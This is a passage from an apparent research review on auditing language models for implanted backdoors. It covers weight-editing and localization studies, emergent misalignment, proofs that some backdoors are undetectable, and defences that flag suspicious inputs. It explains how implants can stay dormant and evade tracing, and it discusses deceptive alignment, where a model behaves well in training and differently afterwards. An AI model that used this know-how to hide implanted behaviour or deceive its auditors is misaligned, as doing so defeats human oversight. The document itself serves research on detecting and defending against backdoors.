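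Some kinds of localization do find sites that matter for changing a model, but Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers by manually analyzing facts they already knew. For the sports data, they trained probes to predict each athlete's sport and looked for the layers where accuracy rose quickly. An auditor searching for an unknown implant has no such labels.

Researchers also can't easily tell whether a localization method is right, because they usually don't know where a model keeps a fact. Comparing methods shows only whether they agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the locations themselves. They trained models with one and seven billion parameters on personal details about 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only a randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

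The researchers then tested three methods for removing information from a model, two of which use localization to decide where to intervene. They ranked the weights by how each method had changed them, then scored the method by the probability that a randomly chosen weight holding the targeted information ranked above one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three scored 0.515, while a method given the correct locations scored 0.915. This result is the most direct support for the premise because the researchers knew exactly where the information was. However, the experiment did not test an audit, since the three methods are designed to remove information, and one of them took its target layers from earlier research instead of tracing the model being tested.

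In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) also ran controlled experiments and rejected the assumption that finding and modifying specific parameters effectively removes unwanted knowledge.

### From facts to behaviors

An implant can be much broader than a false fact about the Space Needle. It might change how a model answers thousands of questions, which might seem to require changes throughout the network.

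Research on emergent misalignment suggests otherwise. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns bad behavior in one narrow area, such as giving risky financial advice, also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. In 2025 Turner and colleagues reported that a single rank-one adapter was enough to cause it. An adapter is a small trainable addition to a model whose original weights stay fixed. A rank-one adapter adds the product of a column and a row to a weight matrix. ROME makes the same form of change, but training determines the numbers in the adapter.

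Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced this with a 14-billion-parameter model. They trained one rank-one adapter on risky financial advice and collected 50 answers from the model to each of eight harmless questions. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply. The researchers doubt other claims about the phenomenon. In their first experiments, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure the model, and it then resisted further training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Turner and colleagues had linked the onset of misalignment to an abrupt turn in the adapter's direction during training, but Rao, Gong and colleagues found that this turn did not consistently accompany the behavior.

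These doubts concern how suddenly the misalignment appears and how durable it is. The finding that a single rank-one change can alter a model's behavior across many topics has held up, so an auditor can't assume that a broad behavior will leave a large or widespread change in the weights. The finding doesn't establish how many layers such a change would work in. The experiment by Wang and Veitch is better evidence on that, since they could alter truthfulness, a broad behavior, from several unrelated heads.

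People can already edit models without tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), for instance, applies ROME to a model's moral judgments using the editing software's default layer.

### Many sites, but not every site

These experiments do not show that every behavior can be installed at every site. ROME did worse at GPT-J's last layer, and 19 of the 24 single heads that Wang and Veitch tried did not match the full edit. Boglioni and colleagues excluded the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two blocks, and the weights they used were scattered across the rest of the network. None of the studies tested every kind of site, and most of the models had seven billion parameters or fewer. These limits do not undermine the argument against certificates, because an implanter needs only one workable site that the auditor's method doesn't flag.

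An edit at a site that tracing does not flag may still be detectable by other methods. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed that facts inserted with ROME can be recovered from the weights. They made hundreds of single-fact edits and trained a model to name the new answer from the edited matrix alone, without any prompt about the fact. On edits it had not seen, the model was right 99.4% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 91.2% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, a more recent model.

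The same researchers could often undo an edit without knowing what it was. They broke the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size, and removed the largest few, where they expected to find the edit. At the best setting for each model, this restored the original answer in 94% of cases for GPT-2 XL, about 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. The technique also helps distinguish edited matrices from unedited ones. An auditor who has a clean earlier version of the model can more simply subtract one set of weights from the other.

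A behavior that tracing doesn't flag can still be detectable. But Youssef and colleagues trained their system on edits made with known methods, and it worked less well on the newer models. An implant made in some other way may not leave the marks their system relies on.

### Active and dormant implants

There is a good argument that localization should work once an implant is active. The final residual-stream vector is the sum of the token vector and all the blocks' outputs, so an implant that changes the model's answer must change at least one of these terms. The change may enter at an unexpected layer, but an auditor can record the residual stream at every layer.

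Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, provide some evidence for this. They fine-tuned three copies of a three-billion-parameter model on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, with adapters throughout the network. They then copied the output of each attention head in the layers they searched, one head at a time, from the misaligned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations toward the misaligned pattern. The same three heads ranked in the top five for all three models.

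The researchers then had each misaligned model generate answers with the outputs of its top five heads replaced by those of the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With top five heads replaced | With five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the top five, so the layer alone does not explain the difference. The test used only nine prompts, and some of the misbehavior remained in every model. Still, a handful of heads accounted for much of a behavior that training could have spread across the whole network. This is encouraging for audits of hidden goals, which affect many ordinary conversations. But Haseeb and Tahir had the original model for comparison and examples of the misbehavior.

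An auditor looking for a backdoor usually has no examples of inputs that trigger it. ROME's formula shows why, on other inputs, an implant can be present in the weights but almost absent from the activations. For an input with key k, the edit changes the block's output by Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, where k\* is the edited subject's key. If (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk is a thousandth of its value for the edited subject, the output moves by only a thousandth of the intended change. The edit therefore has a noticeable effect only when the input's key is close to k\*.

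Causal tracing fails to locate an implant when the prompt doesn't contain its trigger. Without the trigger, the probability of the implanted output is close to zero in the corrupted run and stays close to zero whichever activation the auditor restores. The indirect effect is therefore about zero at every site, including the one that holds the implant, just as it would be in a clean model.

Makelov and colleagues formally define a set of directions as dormant if swapping in values that arise on a given distribution of inputs barely changes the output, while some other value would change it a great deal. Whether the directions are dormant therefore depends on the inputs, and reading activations has the same limit as reading outputs, in that more prompts from the same distribution will not help.

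An auditor could instead set the model's activations to unusual values and see whether it misbehaves. This can switch on a dormant implant without the trigger, but it can also produce false alarms. Makelov and colleagues argue that dormant directions with strong effects are common in ordinary language models, and Wang and Veitch were able to steer a model using attention heads that had no special connection to the behavior. Provoking bad behavior this way shows that the model can produce it, but a model that nobody has tampered with may be just as able to.

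## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Researchers have proved that, for some backdoors, no practical audit can do better than guessing, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear. These proofs are the main support for premise 3, that no efficient test works against every implant. An audit that misses an implant is weaker support, because a better audit might have found it.

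### What makes a backdoor undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The model does well on the bank's test data, but the company has kept a secret key. With the key, the company can flip the model's decision on any application by slightly changing a few details, and it can sell this service to applicants.

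To define undetectability, the researchers compare two sources of models. An honest developer runs an agreed training algorithm, and an implanter produces models with a backdoor. A detector receives a model from one of the two and either flags it or does not. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient detector,

|P(flag | backdoored model) − P(flag | honest model)| ≤ ε(n)

Here n measures the size of the problem, for example the number of details in an application. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The bound ε(n) has to shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² or the inverse of any other fixed power of n as n grows.

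The two probabilities are the audit's power and its false positive rate. If a backdoor is undetectable in this sense, no efficient audit has power noticeably above its false positive rate, so a clean result does not change the buyer's probability that the model has an implant.

A backdoor is undetectable only relative to a particular honest training algorithm. That algorithm has to use random numbers, as nearly all training does, because otherwise an auditor who had the data could repeat the training and compare the weights. The definition describes what happens as n grows, so it gives no figure for a network of a particular size.

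### When the auditor sees only outputs

The theorem on black-box audits applies to classifiers from any training algorithm. It assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Under that assumption, an implanter can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient observer can find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. Someone who holds the backdoor's key can turn any input into one on which they differ.

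This limit is much stricter than the one from sampling. An auditor who runs 10,000 random prompts without a failure can still hope that better-chosen prompts would reveal one. The theorem applies to every efficient method of choosing prompts, including methods that use the model's earlier answers. Even someone who has seen several triggering inputs cannot use them to make a new one.

Access to the weights does not help the auditor find a triggering input, but it may reveal that the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from someone reading the weights, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes it as easy to discover that way. The auditor would then have to reject the model without having seen it misbehave.

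### When the auditor can read everything

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a white-box theorem, in which the auditor has the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. In both, the first-layer weights are random numbers, and training adjusts only what comes after them. One kind, called random Fourier features, applies a cosine to each hidden value, and the other applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The implanter follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and controls only the random numbers. Even so, no efficient detector can tell the backdoored networks from honestly trained ones.

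The proof is a reduction, a standard form of argument in cryptography. For the ReLU networks, it shows that an efficient method for detecting the backdoor could also be used to solve the planted clique problem. In an example of this problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair of people in a population of a million are friends. Someone may then have secretly picked a group and made all its members friends with each other, and the problem is to tell whether this happened. The largest group of mutual friends that arises by chance has fewer than 40 members, so checking every possible group would clearly reveal a planted group of 500, but there are far too many groups to check. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers widely believe no efficient algorithm can solve the problem when the planted group is smaller than the square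 root of the population, which is 1,000 in this example.

The reduction connects this puzzle to the detection of backdoors:

1. An efficient procedure turns any such puzzle into a model. If nobody planted a group, the result looks like an honest model, and if someone did, it looks like a backdoored one.
2. Suppose an efficient detector could tell the two kinds of model apart.
3. Anyone could then solve the puzzle efficiently, by converting it into a model and running the detector.
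4. So if the puzzle is hard, no such detector exists.

This argument does not depend on how the detector works, so it applies to probes, sparse autoencoders, and methods that nobody has invented yet. For random Fourier features, the hard problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on lattice problems for encryption that is meant to withstand quantum computers, so an auditor who could reliably detect this backdoor could also threaten that encryption.

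Neither kind of network resembles a modern language model. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept, because developers normally go on to train a randomly initialized network by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce errors. The backdoor in random Fourier features may also be little use to an implanter. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger manipulations than the key provides.

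### Extending the proofs to larger networks

Later work covers more realistic networks, but usually by changing what counts as an honest model. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) prove white-box undetectability for deep networks and extend the method to language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They assume that honest developers obfuscate their models before release, rewriting them so that they behave the same but nobody can follow how they work. The proof's form of obfuscation is far too slow for practical use. As long as honest developers don't use it, an auditor could treat an obfuscated model as suspicious in itself.

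Choudhary and colleagues prove that backdoors can be undetectable in pre-trained image classifiers, including some built on transformers, but they compare the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce this noisy copy. They study image networks trained in the ordinary way and conjecture, but do not prove, that backdoors in these networks can be undetectable.

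Bogdanov and colleagues use a more natural honest model and allow the detector unlimited computing power. Their theorem covers deep networks whose first layer compresses n input numbers into m values, with random weights that stay fixed during training. Developers can train the later layers in any way that doesn't stretch or shrink the differences between inputs too much. The backdoor key lets its holder change any input substantially while barely changing the model's output, which could, for instance, cause a false negative in a security system.

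If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, any detector's power exceeds its false positive rate by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses a million numbers into 100, the bound is 0.01, so a detector with a false positive rate of 5% would have a power of at most about 6%. The researchers also found a quick test with an advantage of roughly this size, so the backdoor is not perfectly hidden. In their demonstration on pictures of clothing, the layer compresses 784 pixels into 256 values, which gives a bound of 0.57. That is too loose to show much about how well a detector would do, and the researchers leave the exact figure for such cases to future work.

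The white-box proofs compare as follows:

| Proof | Networks | Honest model for comparison | Detectors that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer, random first-layer weights | Same training with untampered random numbers | All efficient ones |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Deep networks and language models | A trained model that the developer has obfuscated | All efficient ones |
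| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | A trained model with noise added to its weights | All efficient ones |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Same training with an untampered first layer | All, apart from a small advantage |

None of them covers a transformer that a developer has trained by ordinary gradient descent and released as it is.

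### Detecting poisoned data without knowing the implanter

The cryptographic proofs show that one method of making backdoors defeats every efficient detector. Pichler and colleagues prove that for every detector, some implanter can defeat it, though the implanter may differ from one detector to the next. Their theorem does not assume that any problem is computationally hard, so it also applies to detectors with unlimited computing power.

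Pichler and colleagues order the detectors in their coin-flip game by how much each one knows:

| Detector | Evidence from training | Knowledge of clean data | Knowledge of the implanter's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | Trained weights | A sample | None |
| Type 1 | Training data | A sample | None |
| Type 2 | Training data | Exact distribution | None |
| Type 3 | Training data | Exact distribution | Exact distribution |

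Each detector can do at least as well as the one above it, because it can train a model on the data or draw its own clean sample. An ordinary auditor is Type 0, so anything impossible for Type 2 is also impossible for the auditor. This is true even if the auditor has a clean reference model, because a Type 2 detector could train any number of them.

The theorem measures how far the clean data and the implanter's data differ by their total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose that this distance is at least 1 − β, and that there are |X| different possible training examples, a number the researchers call the alphabet size. A Type 2 detector can have an error rate of α for every such pair of distributions only if the number of training examples, N, satisfies

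N ≥ ½ log 2α + √[¼(log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) log(1/(2α))]

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the logarithm of 2α is about −1.61. For an alphabet of a million examples, the bound is

N ≥ −0.80 + √(0.65 + 99,999 × 1.61) ≈ 400

This is a modest training set. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁶⁰ possible twelve-token texts, and for an alphabet of that size the bound is about 4 × 10²⁹. With an infinite alphabet, no amount of data is enough, and some implanter can reduce the detector to guessing. The bound does not depend on the size of the auditor's clean sample, so collecting more clean data does not help.

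The square root arises as it does in the birthday problem, where shared birthdays become likely once a group is somewhat larger than the square root of 365. Suppose the clean examples are spread evenly over all the possibilities, while the implanter draws from a secret tenth of them. Until examples repeat, both sources produce a list of distinct, apparently random items, so the detector cannot tell them apart. Repeats become common when N is around √(β|X|).

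Pichler and colleagues also calculated the bound for real data sets, with β = 0.001. For a census data set with about 10²² possible records, a detector would need at least a billion examples. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it would need at least 10^181,252. The ImageNet figure counts every possible grid of pixels, nearly all of which would look like static. The theorem applies to a detector that must work whatever the clean data look like, including data spread evenly over all the possibilities. Real text and photographs have much more structure, which a detector might be able to use.

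The theorem also requires only that the implanter's data differ from the clean data, not that they produce a working backdoor, so some of the undetectable cases may be harmless. The toy classifier in the same paper shows that others are harmful, at least with the detectors the researchers tried.

For small alphabets, Pichler and colleagues prove that detection is possible. A Type 2 detector with error rate α exists whenever

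α > 2|X| exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|²)

where γ is the share of the training data that the implanter replaces. Take the small loan model with 320 possible applications, or 640 once each has a label of "approve" or "reject". If the implanter replaces half the data and α and β are both 0.1, about 9.6 million training examples are enough. The impossibility theorem requires only about ten, so the two results leave a wide gap in which neither settles the matter.

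Universal detection is hard because the detector is not given the distribution of the implanter's data. A Type 3 detector is given it, so its task is an ordinary statistical test between two known distributions. With half the data replaced and β = 0.1, a single training example reduces its error rate to 27.5%, and further examples reduce it more. An auditor will not know the implanter's exact distribution but may be able to justify a weaker assumption, for example that the poisoned examples share a phrase. Such an assumption narrows the cases the detector has to handle, so the theorem no longer applies.

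### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue less formally that without assumptions about how the data are structured, nobody can distinguish a backdoor's trigger from a natural feature of the data. In one experiment, they gave an image classifier a backdoor that made it more likely to answer "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else. They then showed that adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier answer "tennis ball", even though nobody has tampered with its data.

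Only the hat is an implant, but the tennis ball has the same kind of effect on the model. An auditor who flags every such shortcut will also flag many clean models. Khaddaj and colleagues reviewed existing defenses and found that each relies on an assumption, often unstated. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the model's activations, others that the trigger is small or that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones. A defense can fail when its assumption is false.

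Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be how well a model does, on average, on examples with a certain feature after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

so a feature is strong if one more example makes a large difference. Khaddaj and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that if some other feature were stronger, it would itself make a better trigger, and a defense would have no reason to look for the weaker one. Under this assumption their method comes with a guarantee. However, it needs the training data, and it needs many models trained on different parts of them. To illustrate the definition on a small image collection, the researchers trained 100,000. Few buyers of a large language model could do anything like this.

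If a certificate rules out a behavior whatever its origin, the auditor does not have to tell an implant from a natural feature. A bank, for example, does not want a model that approves any application containing a certain phrase, whether someone planted that behavior or the model picked it up by accident.

Bogdanov and colleagues show that every network in the class they study, including the honestly trained ones, contains pairs of very different inputs that it treats as nearly the same. A certificate that a network has no such pairs would therefore be false for every model in the class. No efficient algorithm can find such a pair in an honestly trained network, but someone who implants a backdoor in a network can generate them at will. The buyer needs to know whether anyone can do this for the network in question, and the weights give almost no evidence about that.

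### How much control the implanter needs

The cryptographic proofs assume that the implanter has more than access to the training data. The implanter controls the finished model in the black-box theorem, and controls the random numbers used in training in the white-box theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that this extra control matters. Suppose an implanter can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples, and those examples resemble the inputs on which the backdoor has to work. The model must then learn from the labels which inputs are triggers. A defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so the implanter cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

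Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule from examples of triggering inputs, which an auditor usually doesn't have. It does not show that the auditor could detect the backdoor without those examples, and it is compatible with the theorem by Pichler and colleagues, in which the implanter also works through the data. But it does mean that someone who can only poison labels cannot get the secrecy that a cryptographic key provides.

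### Which certificates the proofs exclude

Taken literally, premise 3 is true if the hardness assumptions hold, because "every implant" includes backdoors in random-feature networks, which no efficient test can find. No white-box certificate can therefore cover every network and every implanter, even if the developer discloses the training data.

Black-box certificates fail for a much wider range of models. If an implanter may have controlled the finished classifier, no efficient series of queries can establish that it lacks a backdoor, whatever its architecture. The exception is a model with so few possible inputs that the auditor can test them all, like the one with 320 applications. The theorem also doesn't rule out detecting a backdoor by monitoring the model in use, where a triggering input may turn up. For poisoned data, the result by Pichler and colleagues excludes a certificate that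 assumes nothing about the clean data or the implanter's data, unless the alphabet is very small.

None of these results rules out the bank's narrower certificate. The cryptographic proofs do not apply because the certificate's threat model covers only the vendor's fine-tuning data. To avoid the theorem on poisoned data, the auditor has to state what the poisoned examples might look like and give the bank a reason to believe that description. An auditor who cannot do so would have to rely on methods that do not depend on detecting a backdoor, such as proof that the vendor carried out the training correctly, which Goldwasser and colleagues suggest as one response to their results.

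It is an open question whether a white-box audit can certify that an ordinary transformer has no implanted behavior when the implanter controls the whole training process. These proofs do not rule out such a certificate, but they give no reason to think one is possible.

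## Proofs that restrict what an implanter can hide

The impossibility theorems concern an auditor who has to judge a whole model before anyone uses it. It is easier to judge whether a particular input is a trigger when it arrives. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) at ARC state this easier task as a game and prove a result that favors the defender, even against an implanter who can alter the model in any way.

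### The game

The game uses models that answer yes or no, all from an agreed class, such as every network of a certain size and design. It has four moves:

1. The implanter, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model f from the class.
2. Chance draws a trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The implanter sees the trigger and chooses an altered model f\* from the same class. It must answer differently from f on x\*, but it may differ from f on at most a share ε of the inputs in the distribution.
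4. A coin flip determines what the defender receives, which is either the original model with an ordinary random input or the altered model with the trigger. The defender has to tell which.

The defender can read the whole model and run it on random inputs from the distribution. For the bank's loan model, ε is the largest share of ordinary applications on which the implant may change the decision.

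The trigger has to be random because otherwise the defender could only guess whether a model had been altered. Suppose two loan models agree on every application except one, which the first approves and the second rejects. If the implanter could choose that application as the trigger, either model could be an altered version of the other.

The implanter must also choose f before seeing the trigger. Christiano and colleagues illustrate why with a class in which each model outputs yes on exactly one input. An implanter who knew the trigger in advance could start with the model that outputs yes on it and switch to one that outputs yes on some other random input, removing an exception at the trigger instead of adding one. Whichever way the coin landed, the defender would almost always receive a model that outputs yes on one random input, along with an unrelated input on which it outputs no.

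### How often the defender can win

The result depends on the VC dimension of the class of models, a standard measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. For example, the class of models that approve everyone above some income has a VC dimension of 1. Such a model can approve or reject any single applicant, depending on its threshold, but no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer.

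For a class of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". More exactly, as long as these values are below one half, the chance of failure lies between ½(d − 1)ε and 15dε.

To do this, the defender runs the received model on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, trains a fresh model on the outputs and checks the fresh model's output on the input being tested. The defender repeats this many times with new random inputs, and flags the tested input if most of the fresh models give a different output from the received model.

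This works because the altered model rarely differs from the original. A sample of 1/(5ε) inputs has at most a one-in-five chance of including any input on which they differ, so most of the fresh models learn only from answers the original would also have given. A classical learning method guarantees that a model trained on m such examples is wrong on at most about d/m of inputs. Because the trigger is a random draw from the same distribution, the fresh models are no more likely to be wrong on it than on any other draw, and the majority usually gives the original's answer. A larger sample would make each fresh model more accurate, but also more likely to have learned from an altered answer.

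No defender can do much better. If the class can produce every combination of answers on d inputs, the implanter can start with a random combination and reverse one answer. The result is also a random combination, so the defender cannot tell that an answer was reversed.

For a class with a VC dimension d of 10⁶ and an implant that changes at most one answer in a billion (ε = 10⁻⁹), dε is 10⁻³. The defender trains each fresh model on about 200 million examples, and each model errs on at most 0.5% of inputs. The chance of failure is between 0.05% and 1.5%. The proof allows false alarms on up to about 1% of ordinary inputs, so a bank with 10,000 honest applications a day could get as many as 100 false alarms daily. Half the inputs in the game are triggers, but the bank might never see one.

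Language models are much more flexible. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* puts the VC dimension of a neural network at roughly its number of parameters. For a model with 10¹⁰ parameters, ε would then have to be about 10⁻¹³ to keep dε at 10⁻³. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, prove that for a simplified transformer the VC dimension can grow as high as

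L · W · log(TW)

up to a constant factor, where W is the number of parameters, L the number of layers and T the length of the input. With 40 layers and inputs of 100,000 tokens, this comes to about 10¹³, and ε would have to be about 10⁻¹⁶. However, their theorem allows the weights to be any real numbers. If each weight takes up 16 bits, there are at most 2 to the power 1.6 × 10¹¹ different models, so the VC dimension cannot exceed 1.6 × 10¹¹. An ε of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ is then small enough.

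Triggers can easily be that rare. In the earlier example of a random 100-token prompt, a particular three-token phrase is still too common, but a particular four-token phrase has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. This rarity defeats an auditor who samples prompts, but it helps a defender who judges inputs as they arrive, because the implant leaves almost all of the original model's answers unchanged and the defender can learn from them.

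The difficulty is the amount of data and computation required. With a VC dimension of 10¹⁰ and an ε of 10⁻¹³, each fresh model needs about two trillion examples, and the learning method in the proof takes exponential time. ARC notes that bounds based on VC dimension are very loose for neural networks. Ordinary training often needs far fewer examples than these bounds require, so a defense built on it would often need fewer too, but it would lack the guarantee.

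### Defenses that run in reasonable time

Christiano and colleagues also study defenders with limited computing power. A class is efficiently learnable if some efficient algorithm can find an accurate model from random examples, whatever their distribution. The defender can use that algorithm to train the fresh models, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The reverse is false, since the researchers construct, in an idealized setting, a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

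Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an implanter can change the output of a polynomial-size circuit (a moderately large network of logic gates) on a single input in a way that no efficient defender can detect noticeably better than by guessing. ARC points out that such circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks, so no efficient method can protect every possible network. It considers this exact construction very unlikely to arise in ordinary training, but worries that trained networks are hard to read in a looser sense. A defender with the implanter's secret key could easily detect the change, which suggests to ARC that information about how a model was made could help when the finished model is not enough.

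Defending a decision tree takes very little computation. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after k different tests receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. The defender runs the tree once on the input being checked and flags that input if its leaf receives too small a fraction.

For a tree with at most 1,000 leaves and a target error rate of 1%, the defender treats a leaf as rare if at most one input in 100,000 reaches it. This means flagging any input that must answer 17 or more different questions to reach its leaf. With at most 1,000 leaves, ordinary inputs reach rare ones at most 1% of the time. A trigger reaches one leaf in the original tree and another in the altered tree. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, and the rules allow very few such inputs,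 so at least one of the leaves must be rare. It is probably the altered tree's leaf, because the implanter chose the original tree before the trigger was drawn at random. The defender then flags the trigger. The proof needs ε, the share of inputs on which the trees may disagree, to be below 10⁻¹⁰.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it examines how the model reached its answer instead of training a replacement. Within this theory, it is the closest to what interpretability researchers hope to do with language models, but there are few other examples. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor that a defender would not find by checking each gate for unusual signals.

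The researchers also prove a slightly weaker bound for a defender who, instead of retraining, draws a random model from those that behave much like the received one. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) apply a related idea to real networks in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and measure how much each change affects the model's confidence in its answers to a new input and to a small set of trusted inputs. If the two effects don't rise and fall together, the model is probably processing the new input in an unusual way. On language models with several types of backdoor, their score ranked a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one in at least 98% of random pairs. This is strong evidence that checking inputs one by one can work, but it doesn't establish an error rate for new types of backdoor.

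### Judging an input is not clearing a model

A buyer cannot use any of these defenses to certify before deployment that a model has no backdoor. The defender waits for an input and decides whether to trust the model's answer to it. The theorem is therefore compatible with the proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected, which concern a defender who has the model but no triggering input. The bank could use such a defense to stop the application containing "blue heron at noon" when it arrives. The defense must act before the answer does any damage, which is harder if the model can take actions itself.

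The assumption that the trigger is random is a more serious limit. It suits an implanter whose method would work for almost any trigger assigned by someone else. A real implanter usually chooses the phrase, and might look for one that already inclines that kind of model toward the altered answer. The fresh models would then probably give the same answer, and the vote would fail to detect the implanted behavior.

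ARC studied the game partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can act differently later. ARC doubts that the voting defense would work in that case. A deceptively aligned model would misbehave when its reasoning indicated that training was over, not on a randomly chosen input. If ordinary training produced the deception, training new models could reproduce it.

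### Installing a trigger rule means learning it

Christiano and colleagues let the implanter choose the altered model directly, whereas Kaneko's result covers an implanter who can only poison the training labels. Kaneko defines a verifier V, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The implanter may choose the input distribution and even run the training, but V may affect the training only through the labels. The training inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is meant to work.

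Let S be the labeled examples, and let h(x) be 1 if a model trained on S shows the implanted behavior on x and 0 if it does not. Suppose the backdoor fails on a share a of triggers and fires by mistake on a share b of other inputs. Kaneko's lemma is that h is itself a learned copy of V, with error

P(h(x) ≠ V(x)) = a · P(V(x) = 1) + b · P(V(x) = 0) ≤ max(a, b)

The proof treats training a model and then checking whether the backdoor fires as a procedure that takes labeled examples and produces a rule. The procedure uses no other information about the trigger rule V, so if the backdoor works, the procedure has learned V from the labels. If the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and fires on 2% of other inputs, the learned rule is wrong at most 5% of the time.

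A defender with as many labeled examples can rerun this procedure and learn V if V is efficiently learnable. If V is not efficiently learnable, no efficient training procedure can install it from labels. A secret key does not help the implanter, because a defender with full access can see a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights could only have come from the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers, and the implanted behavior was a harmless fixed reply. One secret rule depended on the number at a single position, and the other combined all 16 positions in a way that is very hard for ordinary training to learn. The implanter and the defender trained the same base model on equally many examples. With 10,000 triggers, their accuracy on new inputs was as follows, where guessing would score 50%:

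| Model | Simple rule, implanter | Simple rule, defender | Hard rule, implanter | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With only ten triggers, both sides were close to guessing even on the simple rule, and they improved together as the number of triggers grew. For the hard rule, the backdoored models were 82% to 87% accurate on their training examples, so they had memorized many of the labels without learning anything that applied to new inputs.

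In another experiment, the backdoor fired only if the input contained all of k particular strings, with k between 1 and 10. Kaneko recorded how many examples each side needed to get its error down to 5%, trying numbers from 30 to 10,000 in roughly threefold steps. For every k, the median number was the same for both sides or differed by one step. The defender also did about as well as the implanter on three backdoors from earlier research, whose triggers were a sentence structure (84% against 86%), a writing style (80% against 79%) and a statistical pattern of words (88% against 90%).

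### The defender needs examples of the trigger

The theorem covers only reconstruction from labeled examples, not detecting a backdoor, finding one trigger or removing the behavior, so an audit that relies on it could fail for lack of examples. In the experiment with number sequences, half of all random inputs were triggers, so anyone who knew the suspicious reply could have collected examples easily. In the loan model, almost no application is a trigger, so random sampling would rarely find one.

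Kaneko partly addresses this by repeating the experiment on combinations of strings, using labels the defender obtained from the backdoored model. A trigger-search program proposed likely triggers, and the defender labeled each input by whether the model gave the implanted reply. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight strings, it needed about one step more data, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. However, the search program looked for inputs that produced the known reply, so an auditor who doesn't know what the implant does could not set up the search this way.

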